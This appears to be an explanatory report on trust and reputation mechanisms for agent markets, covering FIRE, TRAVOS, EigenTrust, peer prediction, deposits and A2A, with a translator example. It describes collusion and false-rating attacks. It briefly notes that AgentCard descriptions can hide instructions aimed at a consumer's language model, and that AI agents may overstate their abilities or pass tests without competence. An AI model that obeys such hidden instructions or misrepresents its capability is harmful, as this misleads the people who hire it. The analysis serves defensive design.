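Measuring the accuracy of trust values instead of gain can also mislead. *Using Change Detection to Adapt to Dynamically Changing Trustees* (Parhizkar, Nikravan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with nine providers that succeed 20% of the time and one that succeeds 60% of the time. System A estimates the nine exactly but estimates the best provider's success rate at 0%. System B estimates 40% for the best provider and 0% for the others. A's average error is 6 percentage points and B's is 20, but only B leads the consumer to the best provider.

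### When providers change at different speeds

FIRE forgets old ratings at a fixed rate. Player and Griffiths (2020) argue in *Improving trust and reputation assessment with dynamic behaviour* that no fixed rate suits every provider, an objection that Lygizou and Kalles repeat against smoothing. Even a separate rate for each provider would not solve the problem, because the same translator may be stable for a year and then change several times in a month.

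Player and Griffiths developed RaPTaR (Reacting and Predicting in Trust and Reputation), which adds to existing trust models and discards old results only when it detects a change. It monitors a group of providers that it assumes behave the same way, such as translators that run on the same model.

After each new result, RaPTaR splits the group's history into an older part and a newer part, starting with the most recent possible split. It compares the two parts with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. If chance is unlikely to have produced the gap, RaPTaR deletes the older part. For example, if every newer result is worse than every older one, chance would produce a gap that large 10% of the time with three results in each part, but only 3% with four.

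RaPTaR also records the average performance in each period, how long the period lasted and what followed it. If translators usually get worse during the busy season, RaPTaR can lower its estimate before the first bad contract.

The trust model then uses the remaining results. One model that Player and Griffiths tested, the Beta Reputation System, estimates the chance of success as

trust value = (successes + 2 × prior estimate)/(successes + failures + 2)

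The prior estimate is normally 0.5, so three successes and one failure give 4/6, or 0.67. RaPTaR replaces 0.5 with its own prediction, which matters most just after it has deleted old results and has few left.

In simulations with three groups of providers, RaPTaR generally raised the average result by 2% to 5% compared with fixed methods. With the Beta Reputation System and 20 agents that could all deal with one another, RaPTaR averaged about 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.58 for the best fixed rate of forgetting. The advantage was smaller when agents had few providers to choose from, because a better estimate doesn't help much when a consumer has no alternative. All methods did poorly without exploration.

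Much of this benefit may have come from discarding old results quickly rather than from detecting real changes. RaPTaR did about equally well when its test required strong evidence and when it treated a gap that chance would produce 80% of the time as a change. At the lenient setting, it must often have discarded results when nothing had changed. Of the methods that forgot at a fixed rate, the slowest kept 100 results and the fastest reduced a result's weight by 10% per round, compared with about 13% in FIRE. With TRAVOS, a trust model that adjusts for unreliable witnesses, the fastest fixed rate did as well as RaPTaR.

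Parhizkar and colleagues later found that a simpler method did better. They added the Page–Hinkley test to the Beta Reputation System so that a consumer would drop a provider whose success rate fell sharply. After each result, scored 1 for success and 0 for failure, the test adds the following amount to a running total:

result − average result so far + 0.05

The consumer drops the provider when the total falls more than 12 below its highest point. A provider with 45 successes in 50 jobs would have to fail about 17 more jobs in a row to trigger this. The consumer may leave sooner, because the provider's trust value falls with every failure.

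Parhizkar and colleagues tested one consumer and ten providers under five patterns of change, with 20% to 80% of the providers changing. The new method failed significantly less often than RaPTaR in 18 of the 20 settings and tied in the other two. It beat a fixed rate of forgetting in 13 settings, tied in six and lost in one.

The comparison disadvantaged RaPTaR because each provider had its own success rate and there were no groups to learn from. The Page–Hinkley method lost only once, when 80% of providers went from good to bad and back again. The consumer returns to a dropped provider only after dropping all the others. This protects the consumer from a provider that stays bad, but penalises an incapable one that has since improved.

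### A checklist for a fair test

*Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) recommends testing the whole process, from registration to payment, and reporting several measures instead of a single trust score. For a mechanism that selects providers, a fair test should do the following:

1. Include separate incapable and malicious groups. Incapable providers do poor work but follow the rules. Malicious ones could do good work but choose not to, and they accept every request. Give both groups the same average result when they work, so that any difference in consumers' gains comes from who accepts the work and not from how bad it is.
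2. Add honest providers that overestimate themselves, as many current AI agents do.
3. Vary the share of each group, for instance from 0% to 50%, to find the point at which the mechanism stops helping consumers. Introduce false ratings separately, so that their effect doesn't get mixed up with that of bad providers.
4. Change provider turnover and consumer turnover separately, then together, at rates that match the intended market. Report results for newcomers as well as established agents.
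5. Use several patterns of change. Parhizkar and colleagues had providers turn bad permanently, turn bad and recover, alternate regularly, and vary at random. In a fifth pattern, the providers that turned bad were the ones that had started out best.
6. Include several services with different stakes, and limit how many jobs a provider can do at once. Let consumers leave a job undone if no provider is good enough.
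7. Compare the mechanism with random choice, with a simple average of past results, and with an ideal consumer that knows every provider's true ability. Spend equal effort on tuning each rival.
8. Report the average gain, the share of harmful jobs, and precision and recall. Show how many good providers the mechanism shuts out and how long it takes to readmit one that has recovered.
9. Count the cost of messages, storage and checking, and repeat the test with many more agents. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) found that after one agent failed, some Claude models also re-checked the work of others, which can raise costs across a whole system. The tasks were simple arithmetic puzzles, so the effect may differ in real work.
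10. Base statistical tests on differences between whole simulation runs. Consumers in the same run share providers, so treating their results as independent would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

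## Handling false ratings and false witness reports

Suppose the firm's agent has hired a translator ten times, and eight of the contracts turned out well. The *beta estimate*, which is the Beta Reputation System's formula with the usual prior of 0.5, turns this count into a probability:

estimated chance of success = (successes + 1)/(successes + failures + 2)

Here it gives 9/12, or 0.75. If a witness reports another 20 successes and the agent adds them to its own count, the estimate rises to 29/32, or 0.91. The witness may have invented all 20, which would have cost nothing, whereas the firm paid for each of the ten contracts behind its own count.

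### Liars, poor judges and other tastes

An honest report can also mislead the firm. A witness that doesn't read Georgian may mistake a fluent translation for an accurate one, or a witness may care about speed while the firm cares about accuracy. Wu and Konstantinidis (2025), in *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing*, note that customer ratings are inherently subjective and often follow no standard method. The translator may also have treated the witness better than it will treat the firm. Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2006), in *TRAVOS*, give three conditions for a witness's count of successes and failures to be worth as much as the consumer's own: the provider behaves the same way towards both, the witness reports truthfully, and both mean the same thing by success.

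A consumer that only wants to pick a translator can discount a misleading witness without knowing whether it lied, judged poorly or has different tastes. The cause matters more to someone who wants better reports, because the remedies differ. Separate ratings for accuracy and punctuality help when tastes differ but do nothing about lies. Paying for truthful reports may change what a liar says, but it won't help a witness that doesn't know enough Georgian to judge a translation. Fining an honest witness for unusual tastes will only drive it away.

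The pattern of a witness's errors can indicate their cause. A witness that values speed will overrate every fast translator, whoever owns it, whereas a liar's errors depend on which provider it is rating. If a witness is accurate about five translators and far too harsh about a sixth that competes with the witness's owner, lying is the most likely explanation.

### Learning which witnesses to believe

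In 2005, Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, in *On Handling Inaccurate Witness Reports*, extended FIRE so that a consumer learns how far to believe each witness. The consumer treats reporting as one more service and rates it. After hiring a provider, it compares each report it received with the rating it now gives that provider itself:

credibility rating = 1 − gap, if the gap is smaller than the tolerance

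credibility rating = −1, otherwise

The tolerance in the tests was 0.5, on FIRE's rating scale from −1 to +1. If a witness reports +0.8 and the translator then earns +0.6, the gap is 0.2 and the witness gets a rating of 0.8. If the translator earns −0.4, the gap is 1.2 and the witness gets −1. A witness's credibility is the average of these ratings, with recent ones counting more. FIRE multiplies the usual age-based weight of each report by the witness's credibility, and ignores the report if the credibility is zero or less. A witness that the consumer has never checked gets a default credibility of 0.5.

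Huynh and colleagues warn that a low tolerance labels honest witnesses as liars when service quality varies, while a high one lets moderate exaggeration through. Under FIRE's formulas with a tolerance of 0.5, a witness that inflates every rating by 0.4, a fifth of the scale, keeps a credibility of 0.6, which is higher than the default. A witness whose honest reports earn a credibility of 0.9 can tell outrageous lies in up to 47% of its reports before FIRE ignores it.

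The tests used a simulated world much like the original one, but FIRE relied only on the consumer's own experience and witness reports. Some liars shifted ratings by 0.3 to 1 point and others by 1 to 2 points, and the share of liars ranged from none to all. FIRE beat the centralised system SPORAS throughout. When every witness exaggerated, the gains of consumers using FIRE rose at first, then fell, because the good providers they had tried looked worse than untried ones with inflated ratings. The gains recovered as consumers learned to ignore the witnesses. FIRE also remained effective when the liars lied only 25% or 75% of the time.

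These liars distorted every provider's ratings in the same direction, so good providers usually still had better ratings than bad ones. Even SPORAS, which has no defence against lies, performed well when all the liars were too negative. The tests therefore don't show what happens when a group of witnesses praises one bad translator and disparages its rivals.

### Shrinking doubtful reports

TRAVOS also judges witnesses by later experience, but it works with counts of successes and failures. It asks for reports only when the consumer's own evidence is too thin, which limits its exposure to lies. It then handles each report in three steps:

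1. It converts the report into a beta estimate and finds the range that contains it. With five equal ranges, a report of 20 successes and no failures has an estimate of 0.95 and falls in the top range, from 0.8 to 1.
2. It looks up earlier occasions when this witness gave an estimate in the same range, and counts how the consumer's own dealings with those providers turned out. From this count it works out the probability that the true success rate lies in the range. This probability is the witness's *accuracy*.
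3. It moves the report towards "no information" by an amount that depends on the accuracy:

adjusted mean = 0.5 + accuracy × (reported mean − 0.5)

adjusted spread = 0.289 + accuracy × (reported spread − 0.289)

The spread is the standard deviation of the beta distribution, the curve that shows how plausible each possible success rate is. With no evidence, the mean is 0.5 and the spread 0.289. TRAVOS converts the adjusted mean and spread back into counts and adds these to the consumer's own. The table applies the formulas to the 20 invented successes:

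| Accuracy of the witness | Successes counted | Failures counted | Consumer's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.7 | 0.77 |
| 0.9 | 14.4 | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 0.91 |

A witness with no record has an accuracy of 0.2, so the 20 successes it reports count as less than one. If the consumer follows its recommendation and the provider fails, the witness's accuracy drops to 0.04. After ten recommendations that all led to successes, its accuracy is 0.91.

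Teacy and colleagues tested TRAVOS with 20 witnesses and 101 providers, whose success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1. Lying witnesses reported the opposite of the truth, such as 0.1 for a success rate of 0.9. They compared TRAVOS with the Beta Reputation System, using a filter that discards reports far from the majority view. When any witnesses lied, TRAVOS was at least as accurate as the filtered system, and it improved with experience of the witnesses, while the filter did not. When half the witnesses lied, both systems were more accurate than a consumer that always guessed 0.5. When all of them lied, both were less accurate than that consumer, though TRAVOS was the more accurate of the two.

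The majority filter had a small advantage when every witness was honest but imprecise and the consumer had dealt with each one fewer than ten times. Random errors cancel out, so the majority was right on average. A majority filter fails when honest witnesses are scarce, for example when a translator is so new that only its accomplices claim to have used it.

TRAVOS doesn't need most witnesses to be honest, but it needs enough checked reports. When half the witnesses lied and the consumer had ten earlier dealings with each, adding their reports sometimes made its estimates worse than using its own experience alone. This no longer happened at 20 dealings with each witness. A firm that buys one translation a month could take years to reach that number.

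### What a group of liars can still do

A consumer can check a report only by hiring the provider. If it acts on false praise, it soon discovers the lie, but false criticism may stop it from ever hiring the provider. FIRE makes this worse by trying out only providers that have no trust value. A single bad report gives a provider a trust value and so rules out a trial contract. The lying witness keeps its credibility because the consumer never tests the report.

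FIRE is also vulnerable to collusion. Huynh and colleagues acknowledge that the original version gives accurate and inaccurate ratings the same weight, which malicious agents can exploit to gain trust they don't deserve. Suppose one honest witness rates a bad translator −0.6 and four accomplices rate it +1, all in the current round. The original formula gives a witness-based trust value of 0.68. In the extended version, if the honest witness has a credibility of 0.9 and the accomplices are unknown and so get the default credibility, the value is still 0.50. Setting the default to zero would exclude the accomplices' ratings and lower the value to −0.6, but a new consumer would then have no witnesses it could use.

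Accomplices can also earn credibility before lying, by reporting honestly on translators they have no stake in. A witness that has reported accurately once a round for ten rounds has a credibility of about 0.9. If the consumer then catches it in a lie, its credibility falls only to about 0.57, still higher than that of an unknown honest witness.

TRAVOS largely ignores reports from unknown accomplices when the consumer has experience of its own, but a consumer without any is less safe. By the formulas above, four unknown accomplices that each invent 20 successes raise that consumer's estimate from 0.5 to 0.67, just enough for the firm that requires a two-thirds chance. One party could pose as all four under different names, so these methods also depend on some limit on how easily a party can create new identities.

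### Passing trust through a network

A new consumer could learn from other agents' experience if it knew which agents to believe. In *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (2003), Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina proposed giving every agent one score, based on the opinions of agents that have high scores. They designed the algorithm for file-sharing networks, whose members ("peers") download files from one another and sometimes receive fakes.

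Each peer subtracts its unsatisfactory downloads from its satisfactory ones for every other peer and replaces negative totals with zero. It then divides each total by their sum, so that the shares of trust it gives out add up to 1. A peer therefore can't gain influence by reporting 20 successes instead of two. EigenTrust repeats the following calculation until the scores settle:

new score of j = (1 − a) × sum over all peers i of (score of i × i's share for j) + a × j's starting share

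The starting shares belong to a few *pre-trusted* peers, such as the founders of the network. The constant a sets how much trust returns to them each round. In a network of 1,000 peers, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds.

Suppose four agents, P, Q, X and Y, buy translations from one another. P gives all its trust to Q. Q gives 80% to P and 20% to X, which once did a good job for it. X and Y are colluding and give all their trust to each other. With a = 0.2 in the last two rows, the scores are:

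| Pre-trusted agent | P | Q | X and Y together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| P | 41% | 33% | 26% |
| X | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Without a pre-trusted agent, the trust that Q passes to X never returns, so the colluders end up with all the trust. Returning a fifth of all trust to P in each round limits their share to 26%. If X is the pre-trusted agent instead, the colluders again end up with all of it. Kamvar and colleagues therefore call pre-trusted peers essential and stress that none of them may belong to a colluding group. But an open system has no authority to appoint them. Each consumer could instead start the calculation from its own established partners, but this would require a separate calculation for every consumer.

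In the EigenTrust simulations, the network had 63 good peers, three of them pre-trusted. When 40% of all peers were malicious and vouched for one another, about 87% of downloads were fake without EigenTrust and about 10% with it. Good peers sent fake files by mistake 5% of the time, so they account for some of the 10%.

Colluders did more damage when they behaved well some of the time. In a network of 53 good and 20 malicious peers, they did the most damage by sending genuine files half the time, which made 28% of all downloads fakes. Colluders could also divide the work, with some acting as spies that sent only genuine files and gave all the trust they earned to accomplices that sent only fakes. For 500 genuine uploads, a group with spies achieved about 5,000 fake downloads, twice as many as a group in which everyone behaved well part of the time.

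The spies exploit EigenTrust's central assumption that a peer which provides good files also gives honest opinions. But a translator may do excellent work and still lie about its competitors. The firm could give more weight to its own experience, as Kamvar and colleagues suggest for a peer that gets bad service from a provider that treats others well.

The scores are also relative, so a translator's high score may only mean that the alternatives are worse, and a consumer cannot compare it with a two-thirds chance of success. And a single score hides differences between consumers, such as whether they care about speed or accuracy.

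The score calculation also needs protection. Several peers compute each score and settle disagreements by majority vote, so a group that makes up over 40% of the network could influence the results. To stop one party from creating thousands of peers, Kamvar and colleagues proposed making each new member solve a puzzle that computers could not, such as reading distorted text. That makes little sense when the members are software agents, and a deposit would be a more natural entry cost.

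### Paying for truthful reports

Credibility scores and EigenTrust deal with lies after witnesses have told them. Paying witnesses could instead make honest reports more profitable than false ones. But nobody can directly check whether the firm's translation was good, so the payment has to depend on what other customers report.

In *An Incentive Compatible Reputation Mechanism* (2003), Jurca and Faltings proposed a scheme in which brokers buy and sell reports. An agent buys information about a partner before dealing with it and may sell the broker a report afterwards. The broker pays only if this report matches the next one about the same partner.

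Paying customers whose report matches the next customer's rewards honesty if agents tend to repeat their last behaviour. With the settings in Jurca and Faltings's simulation, an agent that has just behaved badly does so again 60% of the time. If the next customer is honest and a match pays 1, a truthful bad report earns 0.60 on average and a false good one earns 0.40. After good behaviour, a truthful report earns 0.88 and a false one 0.12. If 20% of the next reports are false, the truthful bad report still earns 0.56, against 0.44 for the false good one. The advantage disappears when half of the reports are false, so the scheme works only if most customers report honestly.

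The simulation had 5,000 agents, of which 10% always lied and another 10% lied half the time. Liars earned less, ran out of the special currency used to buy reputation information, and lost access to the service. The mechanism eliminated about 40% of interactions in which one side cheated. However, Jurca and Faltings admit that an agent needs only one accomplice to inflate its reputation.

Paying customers when their rating matches the next customer's also fails when bad results are rare. If a translator succeeds 95% of the time, regardless of its previous results, a customer with a botched contract should still expect the next customer to be satisfied. If a match pays 1, the customer would earn 0.95 on average by hiding the failure and 0.05 by reporting it.

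Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) solved this problem in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* with *peer prediction*. A central service uses each customer's report to predict what another customer will say, then pays the first customer according to how accurate the prediction is. In their example, half the products are good and satisfy 85% of customers, and half are poor and satisfy 45%. If the same figures applied to translators, a satisfied customer should expect a 71% chance that the next customer will be satisfied, and a dissatisfied customer should expect a 54% chance.

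The service can use a logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what the other customer then reported. A customer who has had a bad result and reports it can expect

0.54 × ln 0.54 + 0.46 × ln 0.46 = −0.69

If the customer falsely reports a good result, the service predicts 71% instead, and the expected score is

0.54 × ln 0.71 + 0.46 × ln 0.29 = −0.75

Honesty pays better, although a satisfied second customer is still the more likely outcome. Adding a constant makes the payments positive without changing this. Simple matching would reward the lie:

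| Situation | Payment for matching | Peer prediction score |
|---|---|---|
| Bad result, truthful report, others honest | 0.46 | −0.69 |
| Bad result, false report, others honest | 0.54 | −0.75 |
| Average when everybody is honest | 0.63 | −0.63 |
| Everybody always reports a good result | 1.00 | −0.34 |

The last row shows the main weakness of both methods. If all other customers always report a good result, a customer does best by doing the same, and all of them earn more than they would by being honest. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing strategy alone. Honest reporting is also an equilibrium, but the payments don't make customers settle on it, and customers who can communicate have an incentive to agree to lie.

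In *Enforcing Truthful Strategies in Incentive Compatible Reputation Mechanisms*, Jurca and Faltings investigated using trusted reports to remove the lying equilibria. The service might pay a lawyer who reads Georgian to check a contract, then compare customers' reports with the lawyer's. With the numbers above, it would have to use the lawyer's report for about 80% of comparisons before a customer with a bad result gained by reporting it honestly while other customers lied. This may still be affordable, because the service can compare many customers' reports with the same trusted report.

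The payments must also cover both the effort of reporting and whatever the customer could gain by lying, as Jurca and Faltings note in later work. In the example, an honest report is worth only about 0.06 more than a lie. If a competitor would pay the customer 10 to lie, the service would have to multiply the scores by about 150.

Peer prediction suits incapable providers better than malicious ones. The basic method requires the service to know how often good and poor translators satisfy their customers, and it assumes that each translator's quality stays constant. The payments depend on a link between one customer's experience and the next, and Miller and colleagues point out that a seller who deliberately varies the quality may break that link. Differences in customers' tastes also weaken it.

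### False feedback in Create Assemblies

CA has no witnesses, and Lygizou and Kalles conclude that it is inherently immune to bad-mouthing, in which agents spread false criticism of a provider. They say it also withstands unfairly low ratings from a consumer, because the provider lowers its weight for that consumer and avoids it in future. They did not simulate such an attack, and the analysis below is based only on their pseudocode.

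The argument holds for an established provider under CA v2. The translator that has succeeded once for each of 20 customers therefore starts newcomers at a weight of 0.65. If a new customer falsely reports four failures in a row, the weight for that customer falls to 0.49 and the translator turns that customer away, but the average that determines how it treats other newcomers hardly changes.

A new provider has no such protection. Suppose a capable translator does its first GOOD contract well, but the customer reports a failure. The weight falls to 0.45, and the translator then declines GOOD contracts from every new customer, just as an incapable one does after a real failure. It avoids the unfair customer, as Lygizou and Kalles say, but also all the fair ones. The weight is supposed to measure the translator's ability, and the translator has no separate record of whether a customer rates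 fairly.

The rule for retrying harder tasks helps little because it works separately for each customer. The dishonest customer would have to undo its own lie by ordering an easier job and rating it fairly.

Under CA v3, even an established provider is vulnerable to false ratings. The pseudocode doesn't show the source of the performance figure behind the bad label, but Lygizou and Kalles describe it as feedback from the consumer, so a false rating of zero or less should trigger the label. One such rating shuts out every customer at the three upper quality levels in the preprint, which uses a single label, but affects only one level in the published version, which uses separate labels.

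The translator can lose the preprint's single label only after a positive rating for a BAD or WORST job, which no sensible firm would order for a binding contract. Removing the label also does not restore the weights it lowered. If all 20 regular customers ask for GOOD contracts while the translator has the label, newcomers will still start at 0.45 after the label is removed.

The owner of one of the six translators could exploit this by posing as a customer, broadcasting a GOOD request, rating whoever does the job −10, and repeating this until all five competitors have labelled themselves bad. Each competitor rated this way declines the next request, which then passes to one that is still active, so five contracts would be enough to take over the market.

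Inflated ratings have the opposite effect and make a provider accept work it can't do. If an incapable translator's first customer falsely reports a success, the translator fails three more customers under CA v2 before it starts to decline newcomers, just as it would after a lucky first result. If the same customer reports 20 false successes, newcomers start at 0.94, and the translator will practically never learn its limits from customers that buy only once. CA v3 copes better with false praise because a single honest rating of zero or less triggers the label, but this sensitivity also makes it vulnerable to false criticism.

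### Proposed repairs

Lygizou and Kalles acknowledge that inflated ratings lead a provider to misjudge its ability, and that a malicious consumer with many identities could prevent a provider from assessing itself accurately. The second point is hard to reconcile with their claim about unfair ratings, since even one consumer with one identity can mislead a new provider. They propose several repairs but have not tested them.

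One defence against false ratings is for the provider to compare each new rating with the average or median of its existing weights and treat outliers as suspect. This could protect an established translator, but a new one has no existing weights to compare its first rating with. It would also delay the response to a real collapse in performance, because the first bad rating after a collapse is an outlier too. CA v3 was designed to respond quickly to such collapses.

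Lygizou and Kalles also suggest charging consumers a disproportionately high price for poor work that they overrate. This would discourage false praise, but if the price rises with the rating, even an honest consumer has a reason to rate good work too low. Another suggestion is to use credits that agents gain through honest behaviour and lose through dishonesty. Credits could discourage both overrating and underrating, but somebody has to establish which ratings were false, and CA has no witnesses to ask. To counter attackers that tamper with a provider's stored weights, they suggest keeping the records on a blockchain, but this would also protect false ratings from alteration.

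A simpler change to CA v2 is to start inexperienced providers above the threshold. With a starting weight of 0.55 instead of 0.5, two one-time customers have to report failures before a provider declines newcomers. With a starting weight of 0.6, six have to. A dishonest competitor would then have to buy more contracts or create more identities, but a translator that can't do the work would also fail six customers instead of one at the higher weight. The provider could avoid much of this harm by testing itself on documents with known translations after a bad rating. If it passes, it can disregard the rating without waiting for more customers to confirm or contradict it.

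## Deterring providers that accept work they will do badly

CA works only if providers honestly decline work they cannot do, a premise that Lygizou and Kalles state as their Assumption 2. A malicious translator can ignore its weight and accept every contract.

The harm can far exceed the malicious translator's share of the market. Experienced honest translators mostly decline PERFECT requests, so one malicious translator among the six can take every contract at that level before the others can accept a GOOD one. If the firm asked for GOOD work from the start, and three honest translators were willing and equally quick, the malicious one would get only a quarter of the contracts. A consumer using CA should therefore start by requesting the level it needs.

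### The claimed immunities

Lygizou and Kalles go through the standard attacks on trust models and conclude that CA resists several of them. They argue that consumers don't choose providers, so an attacker can't use a good reputation to get work.

| Attack | Lygizou and Kalles's conclusion | What a malicious provider can still do in CA |
|---|---|---|
| Self-promotion (praising itself to win work) | Ineffective, but CA needs a penalty for knowingly harmful service | Take the work without any praise |
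| Opportunistic service (working well only when its reputation is low) | CA is resilient | Work badly all the time |
| On-off (alternating good and bad work) | CA is resilient | Work badly all the time |
| Whitewashing (returning under a new identity) | Ineffective | Keep its old identity, because a bad record costs it nothing |
| Bad service to everyone | CA needs rewards and penalties | Accept every request |
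| Bad service on selected tasks | CA needs a penalty | Choose its victims |

CA resists opportunistic and on-off attacks only in the sense that an attacker doesn't need them. Both are ways to cheat without losing a reputation, which is worthless to an attacker in CA, and both require the attacker to do some good work. Suppose a mechanism bars any translator whose average rating falls below zero, with +1 for a success and −1 for a failure. A cheat then has to complete at least half its contracts properly to stay in business, whereas in CA it can botch them all.

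Lygizou and Kalles call for penalties against three of the six attacks, but the same objection applies to the other three. Penalties would also change CA more than Lygizou and Kalles suggest, because a malicious provider controls its own weights. Somebody else would have to record what the provider did and be able to take something away from it.

### Checking the claim

A check before the job is useful only if the consumer can reject a provider that fails it. The first change to CA therefore treats each acceptance as an offer and lets the consumer make the final choice, as in ConTrust. Reputation then matters again, which brings back the attacks that CA avoided, but attackers have to do some good work to carry them out.

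The consumer can then test a volunteer. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, recommends sending a task with a known answer before the real one. Suppose again that half the translators are capable and succeed 90% of the time, while the rest succeed 20% of the time:

| Test | Capable translators that pass | Incapable translators that pass | Chance that the contract goes well |
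|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 55% |
| One passage | 90% | 20% | 77% |
| Two of three passages | 97% | 10% | 83% |

Even one passage gives the firm more than the two-thirds chance it needs. With the stricter test, it would try about two translators on average before one passed.

A test shows what a translator can do when it tries. A capable but dishonest translator will pass and then deliver a hasty translation of the contract, so tests of willingness to do good work have to look like ordinary jobs. Providers can also prepare for tests they recognise. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) warn in *AgentReputation* that agents may pass standard tests without being competent, and recommend generating new tests.

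The test must also match the job. Chishti and colleagues propose, but have not yet tested, a separate record for each type of task, in which thorough checks count for more than superficial ones. In their example, one agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, but only ten security audits, which automated scanners checked. Another has done 50 debugging tasks and 30 audits, and expert reviewers confirmed that 85% of the audits were successful. The second agent is the better choice for an audit, although a single overall score would favour the first.

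Certificates spread the cost of testing over many consumers. Mittal wants each certificate to include the test and a signed record of the results, so that anyone can repeat the test, and wants a public log of all certificates. The tester could post a deposit, which it would lose if a repeat test showed that it had inflated a result. Repeating a test exposes invented results, but not questions chosen to flatter the provider. A provider may also replace its model after the test, so Mittal would have certificates expire after a set time or when the model changes.

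### Making bad work cost more than it saves

A deposit suits CA better than a test does because it works even when the consumer doesn't choose the provider. The firm could broadcast its contract with a required deposit, and each translator would decide whether the job was worth risking the deposit, so the mechanism would rely on providers' self-interest instead of their honesty.

Suppose careful work costs the translator c more than a hasty draft, and the consumer catches a hasty draft with probability q. Shirking saves c but loses the deposit a share q of the time, so it doesn't pay if

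deposit > c/q

If c is 4 and q is 0.25, the deposit must exceed 16.

Checking more of the work reduces the minimum deposit. If a quarter of the passages in a hasty draft are garbled, checking one passage at random catches the bad work 25% of the time. Checking two catches it 44% of the time and reduces the minimum deposit to about 9, while checking four catches it 68% of the time and reduces the deposit to about 6.

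A penalty for bad results also affects honest providers. If the penalty is 16 and the consumer catches a quarter of failures, a careful translator that still fails 10% of the time loses an average of 0.1 × 0.25 × 16 = 0.4 per contract. An incapable translator that fails 80% of the time loses 3.2, however hard it tries. The penalty therefore also punishes incapacity, which is useful if it leads the incapable translator to decline the work. But an overconfident one will accept and lose money until it learns.

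Catching more failures doesn't reduce this tax. If the consumer caught half of all failures, the deposit could fall to 8, but the careful translator would lose it twice as often and still pay 0.4 on average. But it would have less money tied up. With 20 contracts in progress, its deposits would total 160 instead of 320.

The rule c/q assumes that shirking always produces bad work and care never does. More generally, the deposit must exceed

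c/(q × increase in the failure rate caused by shirking)

In an earlier example, a second check cost the translator 2 and reduced its failure rate from 40% to 10%. If the consumer catches a quarter of failures, the deposit must exceed 2/(0.25 × 0.3), or about 27, to make that check worthwhile.

In *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, Hu and Rong (2025) point out that deposits do little to deter an attacker that gains more from the damage than it can lose. If a competitor pays the translator 20 to ruin the firm's contract, the deposit has to exceed (4 + 20)/0.25, or 96. They also note that large deposits favour wealthy providers and that penalising accidents may drive honest providers away. They recommend small deposits for minor tasks and larger ones as the possible harm grows. Chishti and colleagues would also require a larger deposit from a provider whose ability is uncertain.

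Somebody must decide when a provider loses its deposit. If the firm decides and keeps the money, it can earn 16 by rejecting a good translation. Paying the money to a third party removes this temptation but leaves a firm that received a bad translation without compensation. *The Scalability of Trustless Trust* (2018) describes a system for outsourced computing in which other providers check results, an arbiter enforces the rules and a judge settles disputes. The penalties make correct work a Nash equilibrium, but only if the arbiter and the judge are trustworthy. Checkers can rerun a computation and compare the answers, but this is harder with translations because two good translators may render the same clause differently.

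### Fees and contracts that sort providers

A penalty can also be a cut in future earnings. Lygizou and Kalles describe a reputation system for connected devices that puts providers on a white, grey or black list. Providers on the white list get priority and charge the most. Those on the grey list earn less per job, so a consumer can save money by choosing one of them. TrustCoin, another scheme they consider adding to CA, requires publishers to hold a minimum number of credits before they can publish, and takes credits away for unreliable content. A similar rule in CA would eventually shut out a translator that accepted everything, but it would need a shared record of credits that the translator couldn't alter.

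A consumer can also offer a choice of contracts so that providers sort themselves by skill. Suppose the firm offers translators two kinds of work. A newsletter earns the translator a profit of 3 regardless of the result. A binding contract earns it 10 if the translation is good and costs it 11 if not. The expected profits are:

| Translator's success rate | Newsletter | Binding contract |
|---|---|---|
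| 90% | 3 | 7.9 |
| 60% | 3 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 3 | −6.8 |

The translator does better with the contract only if its success rate is above two thirds, which is the rate the firm needs. The firm doesn't have to know any translator's skill, because each translator's choice shows whether it is skilled enough.

This sorting depends heavily on the firm detecting bad translations. If it notices only a quarter of them and pays for the rest, the 60% translator expects 7.9 from the contract and takes it. To restore the two-thirds cut-off, the firm would have to raise the penalty from 11 to 74. The sorting also requires each translator to know its own success rate, which current AI agents tend to overestimate.

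Lygizou and Kalles suggest contracts of this kind for another problem, in which capable providers prefer easy tasks. If a good translator can earn more per hour translating newsletters than legal documents, the firm has to pay more for the legal documents or leave them to weaker translators.

### Self-written descriptions in A2A

Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) relies on descriptions that providers write themselves. Each agent publishes an AgentCard, and Google Cloud's *AgentCard* reference lists a name, a description, a version and a set of skills among its required fields. A translation agent can list legal Georgian as a skill whether or not it can translate it.

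*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that a provider's card lists each skill as a name, tags and examples, so the consumer has to work out for itself whether the provider suits its task. A provider can sign its card, which lets the consumer detect tampering. But the signature doesn't show that the card's descriptions are true or that the organisation behind it deserves the work. The consumer should also treat the card as untrusted input, because an attacker can hide instructions for the consumer's language model in the descriptions.

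The A2A protocol suits companies that already know each other. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) observed that it operated within organisational boundaries and "assumes trust between Server Agent and Client Agent". Version 1.0 has a status for rejected tasks, so an incapable provider can decline a task, but the protocol doesn't penalise a provider that accepts work it can't do.

### Capability advertising as a market for lemons

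Mittal argues that such descriptions create the problem Akerlof found in the used-car market. In Mittal's model, providers are either reliable or unreliable. Each provider knows which it is, but customers see only its description, and a provider earns more when customers believe it is more reliable.

Mittal's first theorem holds that customers cannot use free, unchecked descriptions to tell reliable providers from unreliable ones. If one description attracted more trust than the others, every unreliable provider would copy it. Customers therefore treat all providers as average. If half of providers succeed 92% of the time and half succeed 55% of the time, customers expect any provider to succeed about 74% of the time.

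If becoming reliable costs money, no provider will pay for it, because customers can't tell reliable providers from unreliable ones, so reliability falls to the lower level. Providers that are already reliable will leave if they can earn more elsewhere than customers pay for average quality.

The second theorem introduces a credential that costs more for an unreliable provider to obtain than for a reliable one. It separates the two kinds if

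cost to a reliable provider ≤ gain from looking reliable < cost to an unreliable provider

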